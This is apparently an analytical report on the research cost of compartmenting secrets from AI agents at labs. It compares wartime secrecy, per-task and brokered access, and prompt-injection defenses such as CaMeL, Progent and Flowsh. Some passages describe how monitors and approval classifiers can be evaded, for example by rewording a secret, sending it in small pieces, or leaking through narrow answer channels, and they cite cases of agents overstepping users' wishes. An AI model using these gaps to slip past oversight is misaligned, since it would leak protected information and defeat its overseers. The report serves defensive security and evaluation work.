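In October OpenAI announced that its frontier models no longer had access to the live web during training. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that the models use a saved copy instead, and that the company intends to keep this rule until it has better safeguards. The models practise finding information, browsing and working with web applications on indexed pages. OpenAI kept some outside connections because it needs them to run and monitor experiments.

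A saved copy of the web probably works well for teaching models to look up facts that don't change. It is less suitable for teaching them to handle breaking news or websites that respond in unexpected ways, unless engineers reproduce that behaviour offline. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparison of models trained on the saved copy with models trained on the live web.

Cole and colleagues found that web search made no measurable difference on hard engineering tasks, but this doesn't settle the question because their agents had already finished training. If offline training makes a model worse at using the live web, the loss may appear only after release. Measures of research activity, such as the number of experiments, would not show this loss.

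OpenAI's red-teaming agents also used hundreds of billions of tokens to test the isolation. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 300 billion tokens would cost $3 million, a small amount for a company of OpenAI's size. The staff time may have mattered more, because engineers had to reproduce the flaws the models found and confirm that each fix worked, and the testing continued afterwards.

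### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In August, Anthropic took a different position and said that its safety guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic supported this claim with a 186-page risk report, and that its argument depended on those guardrails continuing to work.

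Constantin reports that Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October. OpenAI's rule was broader because it also covered training. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have published figures on how much such restrictions hindered research. The available figures therefore come only from OpenAI's account of its own work, and those on substitution cover a single week.

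### What carries over to compartments

Compartments would block the agents that researchers use in their own work from parts of the codebase, the experiment history or internal discussions. OpenAI's published rules didn't do this. The August figures therefore show how a lab reacts when it has to move or postpone work, but not how much worse an agent performs without the information it needs.

The substitution itself probably carries over. If an agent can't work on a secret training recipe, the lab can give it another task. The loss is then the difference in value between the two tasks, not the full value of the first. A lab that measured only how often agents failed inside a restricted area would therefore overestimate the total loss.

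But substitution could be harder under strict secrecy. OpenAI could move chips from Astra to other models quickly, whereas RAND's ISL4 discourages sharing resources between compartments. If OpenAI had been unable to reassign any of the chips that Astra lost in August, about 15 of every 100 chips, instead of 2, would have stood idle.

Moving work elsewhere could also weaken the protection. Switching to a less capable model may be acceptable when the goal is containment, because that model is less likely to break out. But if the lab uses a compartment to protect secrets, researchers might avoid the delays by developing new techniques outside it, where more people and agents could see them. The lab would then have to keep extending the compartment to cover new secrets, and each extension would force more teams to change how they work.

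The effect of a restriction also depends on how long it lasts. Researchers can postpone an Astra experiment for a few weeks and run it once its environment meets the new rules. A compartment might stay closed for years, so work that depends on its contents would never happen unless the lab let an agent in or moved the work inside. But a permanent boundary would give teams a reason to build good interfaces around it, which may not be worthwhile for a two-week pause.

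The monitoring cost may apply most directly to a lab that keeps its secrets in compartments, because OpenAI's monitors already check for data theft as well as attempts to break out. An agent inside a compartment can still read all the secrets there, so the lab would probably need to monitor it even if no other agent could get in.

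## What have compartments cost human research organisations?

Compartments have probably slowed human research, but complaints about delay are much more common than measurements of it. Scientists on the Manhattan Project complained of months of delay, though most of that delay had other causes. The best economic study found that long secrecy orders on wartime inventions delayed later work building on those inventions, except when the inventor had a government research contract. Accounts from AI labs describe slower collaboration but don't quantify the slowdown.

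### The Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, in September 1942. He wanted everyone on it to understand their own part thoroughly and nothing else, according to extracts from his memoir in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood* (2025). One of his worries was that intelligence services learn a lot by assembling scattered facts (Isegoria, *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*, 2025). Groves also claimed in the memoir that his rule made the project more efficient, because it made people "stick to their knitting".

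The physicist Leo Szilard, who worked at the project's Chicago laboratory, thought it did the opposite. He argued this in *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944), notes for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research.

His most serious complaint concerns a period before Groves arrived. From autumn 1940, officials barred groups working on uranium from exchanging ideas freely. Szilard and Enrico Fermi were studying fission at Columbia University, while Harold Urey worked there on separating uranium's isotopes. Szilard and Fermi's measurements implied that a bomb of separated uranium could be small, but they didn't draw that conclusion. British physicists, who could discuss fission and isotope separation together, reached it, and their government told Washington in mid-1941.

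The ban can't have caused the original oversight, though, because two physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had worked out the idea in March 1940, months before the ban began. Fermi also wanted to build a reactor and had no interest in bombs, according to the physicist Mark Oliphant, who visited him from Britain in 1941. The ban may have prolonged the oversight, but nobody knows by how long.

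Szilard gave figures for two other delays. The Army hired an engineering firm that the scientists thought was incapable of the job, and took four months to recognise the mistake. A committee moved an experimental reactor from Chicago to Tennessee, which Szilard says caused a five-month delay. In both cases the Chicago scientists knew enough to object but had no authority, so letting them share more information with each other would probably not have prevented either delay.

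Compartments seem more clearly to blame for two problems that Szilard didn't put figures on. The chemical company du Pont took over the design of the plutonium plant early in 1943, and the Chicago laboratory stopped work on several problems that it thought du Pont was handling. One of these was how to seal 50,000 pieces of uranium in aluminium cans that wouldn't leak. At the end of the year the laboratory found that du Pont hadn't solved this problem, so the laboratory had to start work on it again a few months before the plant was due to open.

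The other problem was what the Chicago staff called the "question-answer game". If du Pont asked only for a safe distance between two reactors, the scientists would make the most pessimistic assumptions and recommend ten miles. Szilard wrote that if they had seen the whole problem, they would have weighed safety against labour and materials and given a very different answer. The site required 180 miles of road and 160 miles of railway.

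Szilard thought compartments had also prevented inventions, because nobody can tell in advance who will find a better method, but he admitted that he couldn't say what those inventions would have been. One later case partly supports him. The Navy had been developing thermal diffusion, another way to enrich uranium, separately from Groves's project. Groves didn't decide to build a thermal diffusion plant until mid-1944, after Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, drew his attention to the Navy's progress. Groves later wrote that an earlier start would have made an appreciable difference to uranium production in the summer of 1945. But his advisers had already considered and rejected the method, so poor communication was only part of the reason for the delay.

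Szilard was not a neutral witness. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, describes him as frustrated and something of a pariah, and reports that Groves disliked him from the start. Some of his forecasts were also too pessimistic. He gave the plutonium reactors and one of the uranium plants about an even chance of working, and all of them worked.

### Fewer walls inside Los Alamos

Groves relaxed his rule at Los Alamos, the remote laboratory that designed the bomb. Oppenheimer persuaded him that the scientists needed to discuss the whole problem, so he let them talk across groups and attend a regular colloquium on the laboratory's work. The Army isolated the site and censored the mail, which in effect made the whole laboratory one large compartment.

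In 1944 Los Alamos found that plutonium from reactors would not work in the type of bomb it had planned. It reorganised around another design within weeks and tested it a year later. Open discussion probably made this easier, because the people who changed jobs already knew something about the new work. But the laboratory also had exceptional staff and a huge budget, so its success doesn't show how much the openness contributed.

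Some staff at Los Alamos still worked without knowing what their work was for, and one group's output can be roughly compared before and after they were told. In a 1975 talk, *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described young Army recruits who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They completed three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them the purpose, they began to work nights and invent better methods. They then completed nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate.

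The briefing may not have caused all of the gain, because Feynman told this story 30 years later and had taken over the group shortly before the briefing. Some of the gain came from enthusiasm, which an agent may not need. But an agent that doesn't know what a calculation is for may also miss a better way to do it.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The laboratory's openness increased what he could pass on, but stricter compartments wouldn't have stopped him, because he worked on that design himself.

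British codebreakers also chose to have fewer compartments after the war. The need-to-know rule had divided the wartime staff at Bletchley Park into many. Bletchley Park's successor, GCHQ, vetted its staff and then shared information much more freely among them, according to a blog post by siginthistorian (2022). Staff still couldn't see everything, and GCHQ could tightly limit who outside the organisation read its reports.

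This approach depends on good vetting. The New York Review of Books quotes wartime intelligence reports that advised against employing Fermi or Szilard on secret work, calling Fermi "undoubtedly a Fascist" and Szilard "very pro-German". Fermi was not a fascist, and Szilard was a Jewish refugee who was terrified of the Germans. Vetting also failed to stop Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union.

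### Secrecy orders on patents

The Second World War also produced something close to a natural experiment. From July 1940, the US patent office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret. An order suspended the patent application and made it a crime to disclose the invention. The office issued more than 11,000 orders during the war, about one for every 25 applications, on subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. At the end of November 1945, the government cancelled nearly all of them at once.

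Daniel Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that common end date to measure the effect of secrecy. Officials had picked the more important inventions to keep secret, so comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would have been misleading on its own. But the length of secrecy varied, since an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from mid-1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with others from the same year and technical class, then checked whether the difference depended on the filing year. He measured follow-on invention by counting citations in later patents, up to 1979.

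Among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive at least one citation than those from 1940. Contractors' patents showed no detectable effect, perhaps because contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. The effect came entirely from citations by others, not from inventors citing their own earlier patents, as one would expect if secrecy mainly hurts people outside the compartment.

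The loss was mainly a delay. Patents with shorter secrecy received more citations from inventions filed three or four years later, but the gap then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions, not a permanent loss. For applications from 1940 and 1941, a secrecy order added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent. At the eight-month halving time described earlier, the compute needed for a given AI capability would halve almost four times in that period, so the same delay could matter much more in AI.

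The orders also seem to have kept the inventions out of print. Gross traced 1,143 new technical terms from patent titles of the period. Before 1945, terms from secret patents were no more common in other patents or in digitised books than terms from ordinary patents. Use of the terms from secret patents jumped once the orders ended. This test would miss espionage, since a foreign government that stole an invention would have had little reason to publish it.

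Firms that received many secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected technologies, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. This was probably partly because they couldn't profit from a secret invention. That reason doesn't apply to a lab that hides a technique from some of its own agents, because the lab can still use the technique. Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents, most of which stayed secret after 1945.

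The First World War cut scientists off from journals and colleagues in enemy countries. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad then published fewer papers in top journals, compared with those who had relied on research at home.

### Tents at OpenAI

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was using "information tenting", which limits each project's code, data and conversations to people the company has admitted to that project. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff needed clearance to discuss it with the team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that tenting made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. One person told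 the Financial Times that at first people had "everything or nothing", but that the company later gave more people access to just the parts they needed. Some of the slowdown may therefore have come from all-or-nothing permissions, which a lab can improve.

The tents covered only part of the company's work. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that most of its code was in one repository, so anyone with access to it could see details of many projects unrelated to their own. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. One source also said that in August an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. That is a lot of engineering time to divert, even if the move is temporary,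 though it went to much more than compartments.

*Reflections on OpenAI* reports that the best research managers connected many separate efforts and combined them into a larger training run. Stricter compartments might disrupt this work, because a manager can do it only with access to all those efforts.

Other labs have built physical barriers. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building closed to other staff, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. None of these accounts gives a figure for the research lost, and people who talk to reporters may be unusually frustrated with the rules.

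### From people to agents

Some of these costs should be much smaller for agents. A person needs vetting and then time to learn a project. A lab can test one model and admit a thousand copies, and each copy can read its briefing in minutes if the briefing fits in its context window. But the copies share any weakness the test misses, so an attack that gets a secret out of one copy will probably work on the others.

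Agents also have no careers to protect. In 1943 the project cancelled a reactor design that many people in Chicago had spent months on, and Szilard wrote that this had an "intensely demoralizing effect". An agent can move to another task without losing morale or a publication. It also cannot resign and join a competitor, which people often do. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Google lost two prominent researchers in one month, Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic. People who leave take their experience with them even if they reveal no secrets, but a lab can delete an agent's context when a project ends.

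For the same reason, a lab can't deter an agent by threatening it with the loss of its job, the penalty described in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The lab has to rely on training, permissions and monitoring instead.

AI agents should still face the problems that come from dividing the information itself. Two facts in different compartments are just as hard for agents to combine as for people, and a job like sealing the uranium can still go undone while each side assumes the other is doing it. An agent given a narrow question has the same difficulty as the Chicago scientists, because it can't see what the answer is for.

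The loss of informal contact could be worse for agents. People in compartments still talk to friends and former colleagues, and they sometimes ignore the rules. Bush learned only through private conversations with three scientists that a split in authority over materials was endangering the Chicago work. The Chicago staff also disobeyed a September 1942 directive that, according to Szilard, would have stopped work on the water-cooled reactor that du Pont later chose. An agent has only the channels that the lab gives it, and a lab wouldn't want an agent that disobeys directives. File permissions would enforce a mistaken rule as strictly as a sensible one. The human record may therefore understate how much productivity a lab would lose by applying the same rules to agents.

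Agents could also force a lab to hide more information. The size and complexity of OpenAI's main repository may once have deterred some attackers, AsiaOne reports, but AI agents can now search it. In October, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Groves worried about spies who piece together scattered facts, and an agent can do that in minutes. If an agent can work out a secret training recipe from ordinary code and logs, the lab has to put that code and those logs inside the compartment too, and more of its everyday work will then depend on files that most agents can't open.

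## Can controlled access recover some of the lost usefulness?

Controlled access can probably recover much of the lost usefulness, though no published study has tested this with research agents and a lab's real secrets. In the closest experiment, agents that needed approval only for risky actions completed 68% of command-line tasks and 88% of office tasks, compared with 78% and 96% in a loosely restricted environment. When nobody was available to approve actions, they completed about 60% of each type of task.

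Instead of keeping a compartment permanently closed, a lab can open files for one task at a time, have an intermediary answer questions about them, let agents read widely but control what information leaves, or let agents run a secret method without seeing how it works.

### Opening files for one task

With per-task access, somebody submits a task, and a person or program decides which files and tools it needs. The lab starts a fresh copy of the model, gives it access to them, and removes that access when the task ends or a time limit runs out. In the earlier `time_limit` example, the agent would get access to the third caller for an hour, correct it, run the hidden test, and then lose access.

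Giving the agent access only to the files each task needs limits how much any one session can leak. An attacker who takes control of the agent gets only the files opened for the current task, but those files are no safer than before.

A session leaves behind code, notes and logs that may contain the secret, so closing the files afterwards isn't enough. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require working copies to expire automatically, for example at the end of a project or when the machine loses its network connection. The next agent then starts without the last one's notes, which led to worse results in the CORAL experiments.

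The harder problem is knowing which files to request, since the agent in the `time_limit` example wouldn't have known to ask for the third caller. A lab could let its search tool report that a closed file contains a match without showing the file. The agent would then know what to request, but a spy using the same tool would also learn which closed files to target.

### Asking an intermediary

Under brokered access, people can get answers based on secret files without opening the files themselves. In RAND's fictional company, a colleague had to write each answer for Dr. Chen, but an agent inside the compartment could write one in minutes. It would read the question and the secret files, draft a reply, and check the draft against rules on what information may leave the compartment. The lab could then delete the session.

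*APPA* (2026) describes a system of this kind, in which the main agent starts a temporary copy of itself to read restricted material. The copy can return only an answer in a limited form, such as a choice from a list, and the main agent continues without seeing the material. The system's utility was between 64% and 91%, and the researchers observed no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs.

A fixed form limits how much each answer can reveal. An answer with four possible values carries at most 2 bits, so 1,000 answers carry at most 250 bytes, or about 40 words of English. That is far too little for a repository but perhaps enough for the main idea of a training recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that insights can leak through such narrow channels, and Wen's agents recovered hidden labels in much this way. A lab would therefore need to limit the number of questions as well as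 the form of the answers.

An intermediary that can reply only "better", "worse", "no change" or "unknown" is also less helpful, because it can't point out that a question rests on a mistake. It could do so in a written summary, but summaries are harder to check for leaks. Neither format fully replaces browsing, which worked best for Wen's agents.

### Reading widely but sending out little

A lab could instead let an agent read nearly everything inside a sealed environment and route all its output through one checkpoint. The checkpoint examines each output's sources and destination, releases it if the rules allow, and otherwise sends it to a person to decide.

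Giving an agent broad access and checking its output before release should preserve most of the benefit of seeing the whole codebase, experiment history and internal discussions. But one session may hold dozens of secrets, so one mistake in that check could release far more than a mistake in a small compartment would.

The output also has to go to somebody. If the agent reads a secret recipe and then reports to a researcher who isn't cleared for it, the recipe has left its compartment without leaving the company. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, describe a command-line system for agents that can deal with this by giving each file a list of permitted readers. Anything the agent derives from two files gets only the readers on both lists:

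{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The system records which files each command opens and keeps file changes separate until it has checked them. It checks network requests before they go out, because nobody can take back information that has reached an outside server. It also stores the reader lists with the files, so restrictions still apply when a new session reads an old session's notes.

The drawback is that the lists of permitted readers only get shorter. An agent that draws on ten compartments may write a report that almost nobody is allowed to read, and someone with the authority to release it must then decide what to remove.

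RAND's ISL4 measures also include planting slightly altered versions of secret recipes, so that a leaked copy can be traced to whoever had it. This could cause trouble for agents that read widely. An agent that doesn't know which version it has could waste compute on the wrong settings, or compare two teams' results without realising that their recipes differ.

### Running a method without seeing it

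Some tasks need only the output of a secret method. Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, a commercial service for training AI models, shows how an interface can hide a method while leaving researchers a lot of control. The researcher writes a short program on an ordinary computer, including the training data and the loss function, which scores the model's errors. The program then uses four main commands:

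- `forward_backward` sends the data and calculates how the model's weights should change.
- `optim_step` makes the change.
- `sample` generates text from the updated model.
- `save_state` stores the progress.

Thinking Machines' software spreads the work over many chips and recovers from hardware failures. The researcher never sees that software and can switch models by changing one line of text.

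Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* argues that labs should want this kind of separation for their own staff. It guesses that 90% of the researchers at leading labs who fine-tune models run their scripts on machines that can access the weights. These researchers can normally see the model's architecture too. An interface like Tinker could keep the weights and architecture from both the researchers and their agents.

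How much an interface like Tinker's protects depends on where the valuable secrets are. Redwood Research thinks that changes to architecture account for a minority of algorithmic progress since the transformer. Tinker's users write their own loss functions and training loops, so such an interface wouldn't hide secrets in those. Tinker also lets customers download the weights they have trained, which a lab would have to disable.

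A lab could hide more by offering a narrower command, such as one that takes a mix of training data, trains a small model on it with the secret recipe, and returns the score. An agent could then try hundreds of mixes without seeing the recipe or waiting for someone to write a summary. This may be the best arrangement for work that uses a secret without changing it, because the agent can still try things and measure the results.

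An agent can't improve what the interface hides, though. Tinker supports only LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Thinking Machines believes LoRA works as well as full training for many important uses, and also uses it to share the same chips between several customers' runs. But a researcher who wants to change the architecture, or find out why a run is slow, needs the hidden code.

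Detailed error messages would help the agent but could reveal the method. Running times and scores could also reveal it if the agent changes one input at a time. A lab would therefore have to limit the number of runs, which would reduce the benefit.

### METR's secret copies

METR, which evaluates unreleased models for AI developers, already combines shared tools with closed projects. Its agent programs are public, and its core staff can read the code that analyses the results. According to a description from February 2026, METR makes a separate copy of this code for each confidential evaluation, which only the people working on that evaluation can open. Only they can run the model or see its output, and everyone refers to the model by a codename.

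Someone outside the evaluation therefore loses access to the details of one model but keeps almost everything needed for other work. This is possible because the secret is an input to METR's tools, which aren't secret themselves. An AI lab could do the same if it kept a training recipe in a few separate files on top of a shared training program. It would be much harder if the code for the secret technique were spread throughout the program.

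The copies also need maintenance. If METR ran six confidential evaluations at once, someone would have to apply each bug fix in the shared code to all six copies as well. An improvement made in a confidential copy would help nobody else until someone removed the confidential parts and moved it to the shared version. METR gives no figure for this work, and an organisation of its size has far fewer projects to keep apart than a large lab.

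METR's staff guidance also warns that confirming a lack of access to something can reveal information by exclusion. An AI agent could reveal information in the same way by explaining which compartment it wasn't allowed to access.

### What did fine-grained limits cost in tests?

Most of the measurements come from defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. These defences limit which tools an agent can use and where data can go, as a lab would to protect its secrets. But they assume that the user is loyal and the attacker is an outsider, and many of the tests use office work. *AgentDojo* (2024), the most common test, has 97 tasks and 70 tools for work such as email, banking and travel, so its results are only a rough guide to how much productivity a lab would lose by protecting its research.

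CaMeL, a defence from 2025, uses two models. One sees the user's request but not the untrusted data, and writes a program for the whole task. The other reads the emails or web pages but can't use tools. Software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the security rules before each action. In its developers' tests, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

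*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls CaMeL's performance comparable to that of an undefended agent, but a later test found a larger loss. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that required several agents. It lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers hadn't turned on any rules about where data could go, so this loss came only from separating planning from reading.

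Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw the data. That would be a serious handicap in research, where one result often determines the next experiment. A lab could reduce the loss by treating its own experiment results as trustworthy, so that the planning model could read them.

Progent is closer to per-task access. A language model writes a list of permitted actions for each task and revises it as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks an agent to do whatever a certain email says. At first the agent may only search for that email. If the email asks for a Slack message, adding permission to send it requires approval. Once the agent knows who should get the message, the permission is automatically narrowed to that recipient. A logic-checking program, not the language model, determines whether a revision adds permissions.

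*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) found that limiting an agent's permissions and revising those limits cut successful attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent remained about as useful. Only 6% of the revisions added permissions. In the main test, the system approved all of these automatically. When a person reviewed them instead, no attacks succeeded.

This is encouraging, but the researchers let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools throughout. Their result suggests that a lab can tightly limit what an agent does with little loss of usefulness. It is much weaker evidence that a lab can limit what an agent reads, as a compartment does, with equally little loss.

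Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh in 2026 with GPT-6.2 Sol, running each of 89 command-line tasks and 17 office tasks three times. The strict setup let commands read files but not change them, and blocked most network access. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded with and without someone to approve exceptions.

| Setup | Command line, with approver | Command line, no approver | Office, with approver | Office, no approver |
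|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose limits | 78% | 78% | 96% | 94% |
| Standard limits | 64% | 65% | 76% | 76% |
| Strict limits | 2% | 2% | 47% | 47% |
| Flowsh | 68% | 62% | 88% | 59% |

With loose limits and no approver, every attack that reached the model succeeded. Flowsh blocked them all. It needed 0.4 approvals per completed command-line task and 1.2 per office task, while the loose setup would need 9.7 and 6.7 for the same security.

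Much of the loss on the command-line tasks may be fixable. Flowsh completed 26 fewer runs than the loose setup, and 21 of its failures occurred because it shuts down every program a command started, including servers the task needed to keep running. But the files in these tasks were all labelled public, so the result doesn't measure how much keeping secrets reduces usefulness.

The office tasks are more informative about secrecy. When a task combined confidential data with untrusted data, Flowsh succeeded in 21 of 27 runs with an approver and 6 of 27 without one. A research agent would be in the same position if it read a secret recipe and then opened a paper from the web. A lab would probably need stricter rules than Flowsh's, which let the agent send out confidential data freely as long as it had read only trusted material.

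### How much reviewing would people have to do?

If success depends on having an approver, the approver's time becomes part of the cost. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 agent sessions a day, each session makes two requests, and a person needs five minutes to review each one:

1,000 × 2 × 5 minutes = 10,000 minutes ≈ 167 hours a day

That is work for about 21 people on eight-hour days, and they would need to know enough about the research to judge the requests. If each session made 30 requests, the total would be 2,500 hours. The agents would also have to wait, for much longer than five minutes at night or whenever a queue formed.

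Better planning can reduce the number of approval requests. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) told an agent which rules applied to its tools, so it could look for a permitted route before asking. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it completed 59% of AgentDojo's tasks with no approvals, compared with 24% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action. The first agent also made up to 2.9 times fewer requests.

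Some of the saving came from asking people to approve information instead of actions. If an email lists ten jobs, a person can confirm once that the email is genuine, and the agent can then do all ten. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out the equivalent for secrets, which would let a person approve once that confidential data be treated as less confidential. They kept separate approval for each action because whether it is safe to release something depends on who will receive it and why. A lab protecting secrets would therefore probably save less.

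### Can software approve the requests?

Anthropic has replaced most human approvals in its coding agent, Claude Code, with an automated classifier. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

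The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than a lab's security staff. People also seem to take larger decisions more seriously. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, but only 3% of individual requests. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each request might do much better than the testers, but the decline over a session is a reason to be cautious about giving 21 people this job.

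The classifier sometimes blocks ordinary actions and allows dangerous ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

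These rates give a rough idea of what automated approval could do for the lab with 2,000 requests a day. Suppose 1% of the requests, or 20, would leak a secret. The classifier would miss about one of them and wrongly block about eight of the other 1,980. Having people review only the 27 or so blocked requests would take a little over two hours a day instead of 167. But reviewers as inattentive as the testers would let about 17 of the 20 leaks through.

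The classifier might do worse on research secrets than on these tests. Anthropic shows it only the user's messages and the agent's actions, to stop the agent from talking it into a bad decision. It can see the text an agent is trying to send, but not the secret file the text came from, so it might not recognise a reworded training recipe. It could also miss a secret that an agent sends in small pieces, each harmless alone.

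A wrongly blocked request usually does little harm, because the agent can try another way or ask a person. A missed leak can't be reversed, and one a day would be far too many if each contained a valuable technique. The classifier would therefore suit requests for ordinary code and logs, which probably make up most of the volume. For the most valuable secrets, a lab could keep human review and use narrow interfaces so that few requests need it.

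## How could a lab measure the cost and weigh it against a theft?

A lab could measure the lost productivity by randomly assigning real research tasks to agents with full or compartmented access. No lab appears to have published such a trial, so for now any estimate of the overall slowdown depends on invented inputs. In one plausible case, agents complete 23% fewer tasks and the whole lab works about 13% more slowly. If a theft would erase a six-month lead, the compartments would then have to cut the yearly chance of a theft by about 26 percentage points to be worthwhile.

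### A trial with real tasks

The lab would first decide where to put the compartment boundaries, and so which files, experiment records and discussions each agent would lose. It would then take tasks from researchers' ordinary requests and randomly assign each to an agent with full access or one with only the access the boundaries allow. All the agents would use the same model and have the same budget of time, tokens and chips. Another group could have compartmented access plus an intermediary to broker further access, which would show how much of the lost productivity the intermediary recovers.

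The lab should randomise separately within each type of task, because success varies widely between types. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. If one group happened to get more training-run checks, it would look better regardless of its access to context and tools.

A similar trial at METR went wrong because of how developers chose their tasks. From August 2025, METR (2026) had 57 software developers submit more than 800 tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of their no-AI tasks. METR concluded that the results were unreliable and probably underestimated AI's effect on productivity.

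Researchers at a lab might hold back the tasks that depend most on other teams' work, which would make compartments seem to reduce productivity less than they do. The lab could prevent this by selecting tasks automatically from everything people ask agents to do and counting abandoned tasks as failures.

Unlike human subjects, fresh copies of a model can attempt the same task with each kind of access and have no memory of the other attempt. This doubles the compute but removes differences in task difficulty between the groups. A researcher who supervised both attempts would remember the first, so a different person should supervise each one.

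| Measure | How the lab could record it |
|---|---|
| Success | Run every test, including those inside the compartment |
| Human interventions | Count corrections, and log any closed information that a person supplies |
| Time | Measure from the request to the accepted result, including waits for approval |
| Repeated experiments | Compare new runs with the full experiment history, and add up the chip-hours spent on repeats |
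| Quality | Have someone with full access review the work without knowing which group it came from |

The hidden tests would catch errors like the one in the `time_limit` example. OpenAI used an AI classifier to measure its own success rates and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Excluding such tasks from an access trial could hide part of the productivity loss, because restricting access to files that would confirm a result makes more outcomes uncertain.

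A lab could measure the time lost to restrictions by adapting the pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants used either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of human work to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. A lab could instead give everyone the same model, vary its access to context and tools, and measure how many extra hours the restricted group needs to match the other group.

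### Why short tasks would miss lost ideas

A compartment can keep an agent from having an idea without making any task fail. Suppose one team finds a better filter for long documents, and an agent on another team would have combined it with a new training schedule. If that agent can't read about the filter, nobody requests the combined experiment, and a trial that counts failed tasks misses the loss.

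Valuable ideas are also too rare for a trial of a few hundred tasks to capture reliably. If one task in 2,000 led to a major idea that drew on another team's work, a group of 320 tasks would have only about a 15% chance of including such a task. Even then, the trial might end before anyone knew what the idea was worth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that researchers can wait a long time to learn whether an algorithmic change improved a model.

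Trials on short tasks also understate small losses that accumulate over a long project. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, calculates that if each step succeeds 99% of the time, a project of 100 steps succeeds only 36.6% of the time (0.99^100). If a compartment lowered each step's success rate to 98%, the change would be hard to detect in a trial of single steps, but the project would succeed only 13% of the time. This assumes nobody corrects errors along the way, so the drop would be smaller in a project with good checks.

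The ideas that agents fail to produce because of restrictions may not matter much yet. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers credited Codex with helping to generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. As agents contribute more ideas, a trial that counts only completed tasks will miss more of the productivity lost to restrictions.

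A lab could better estimate the lost productivity by giving each team one kind of access for several months and comparing the improvements that reach the lab's main models. It would have few teams to compare, so any difference could still be due to chance. The lab could also take the improvements it adopted last year, trace what people and agents read beforehand, and count how many improvements drew on material that the new restrictions would block. That count would probably be too high, because people and agents open many files they don't need.

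### Metrics for automated research

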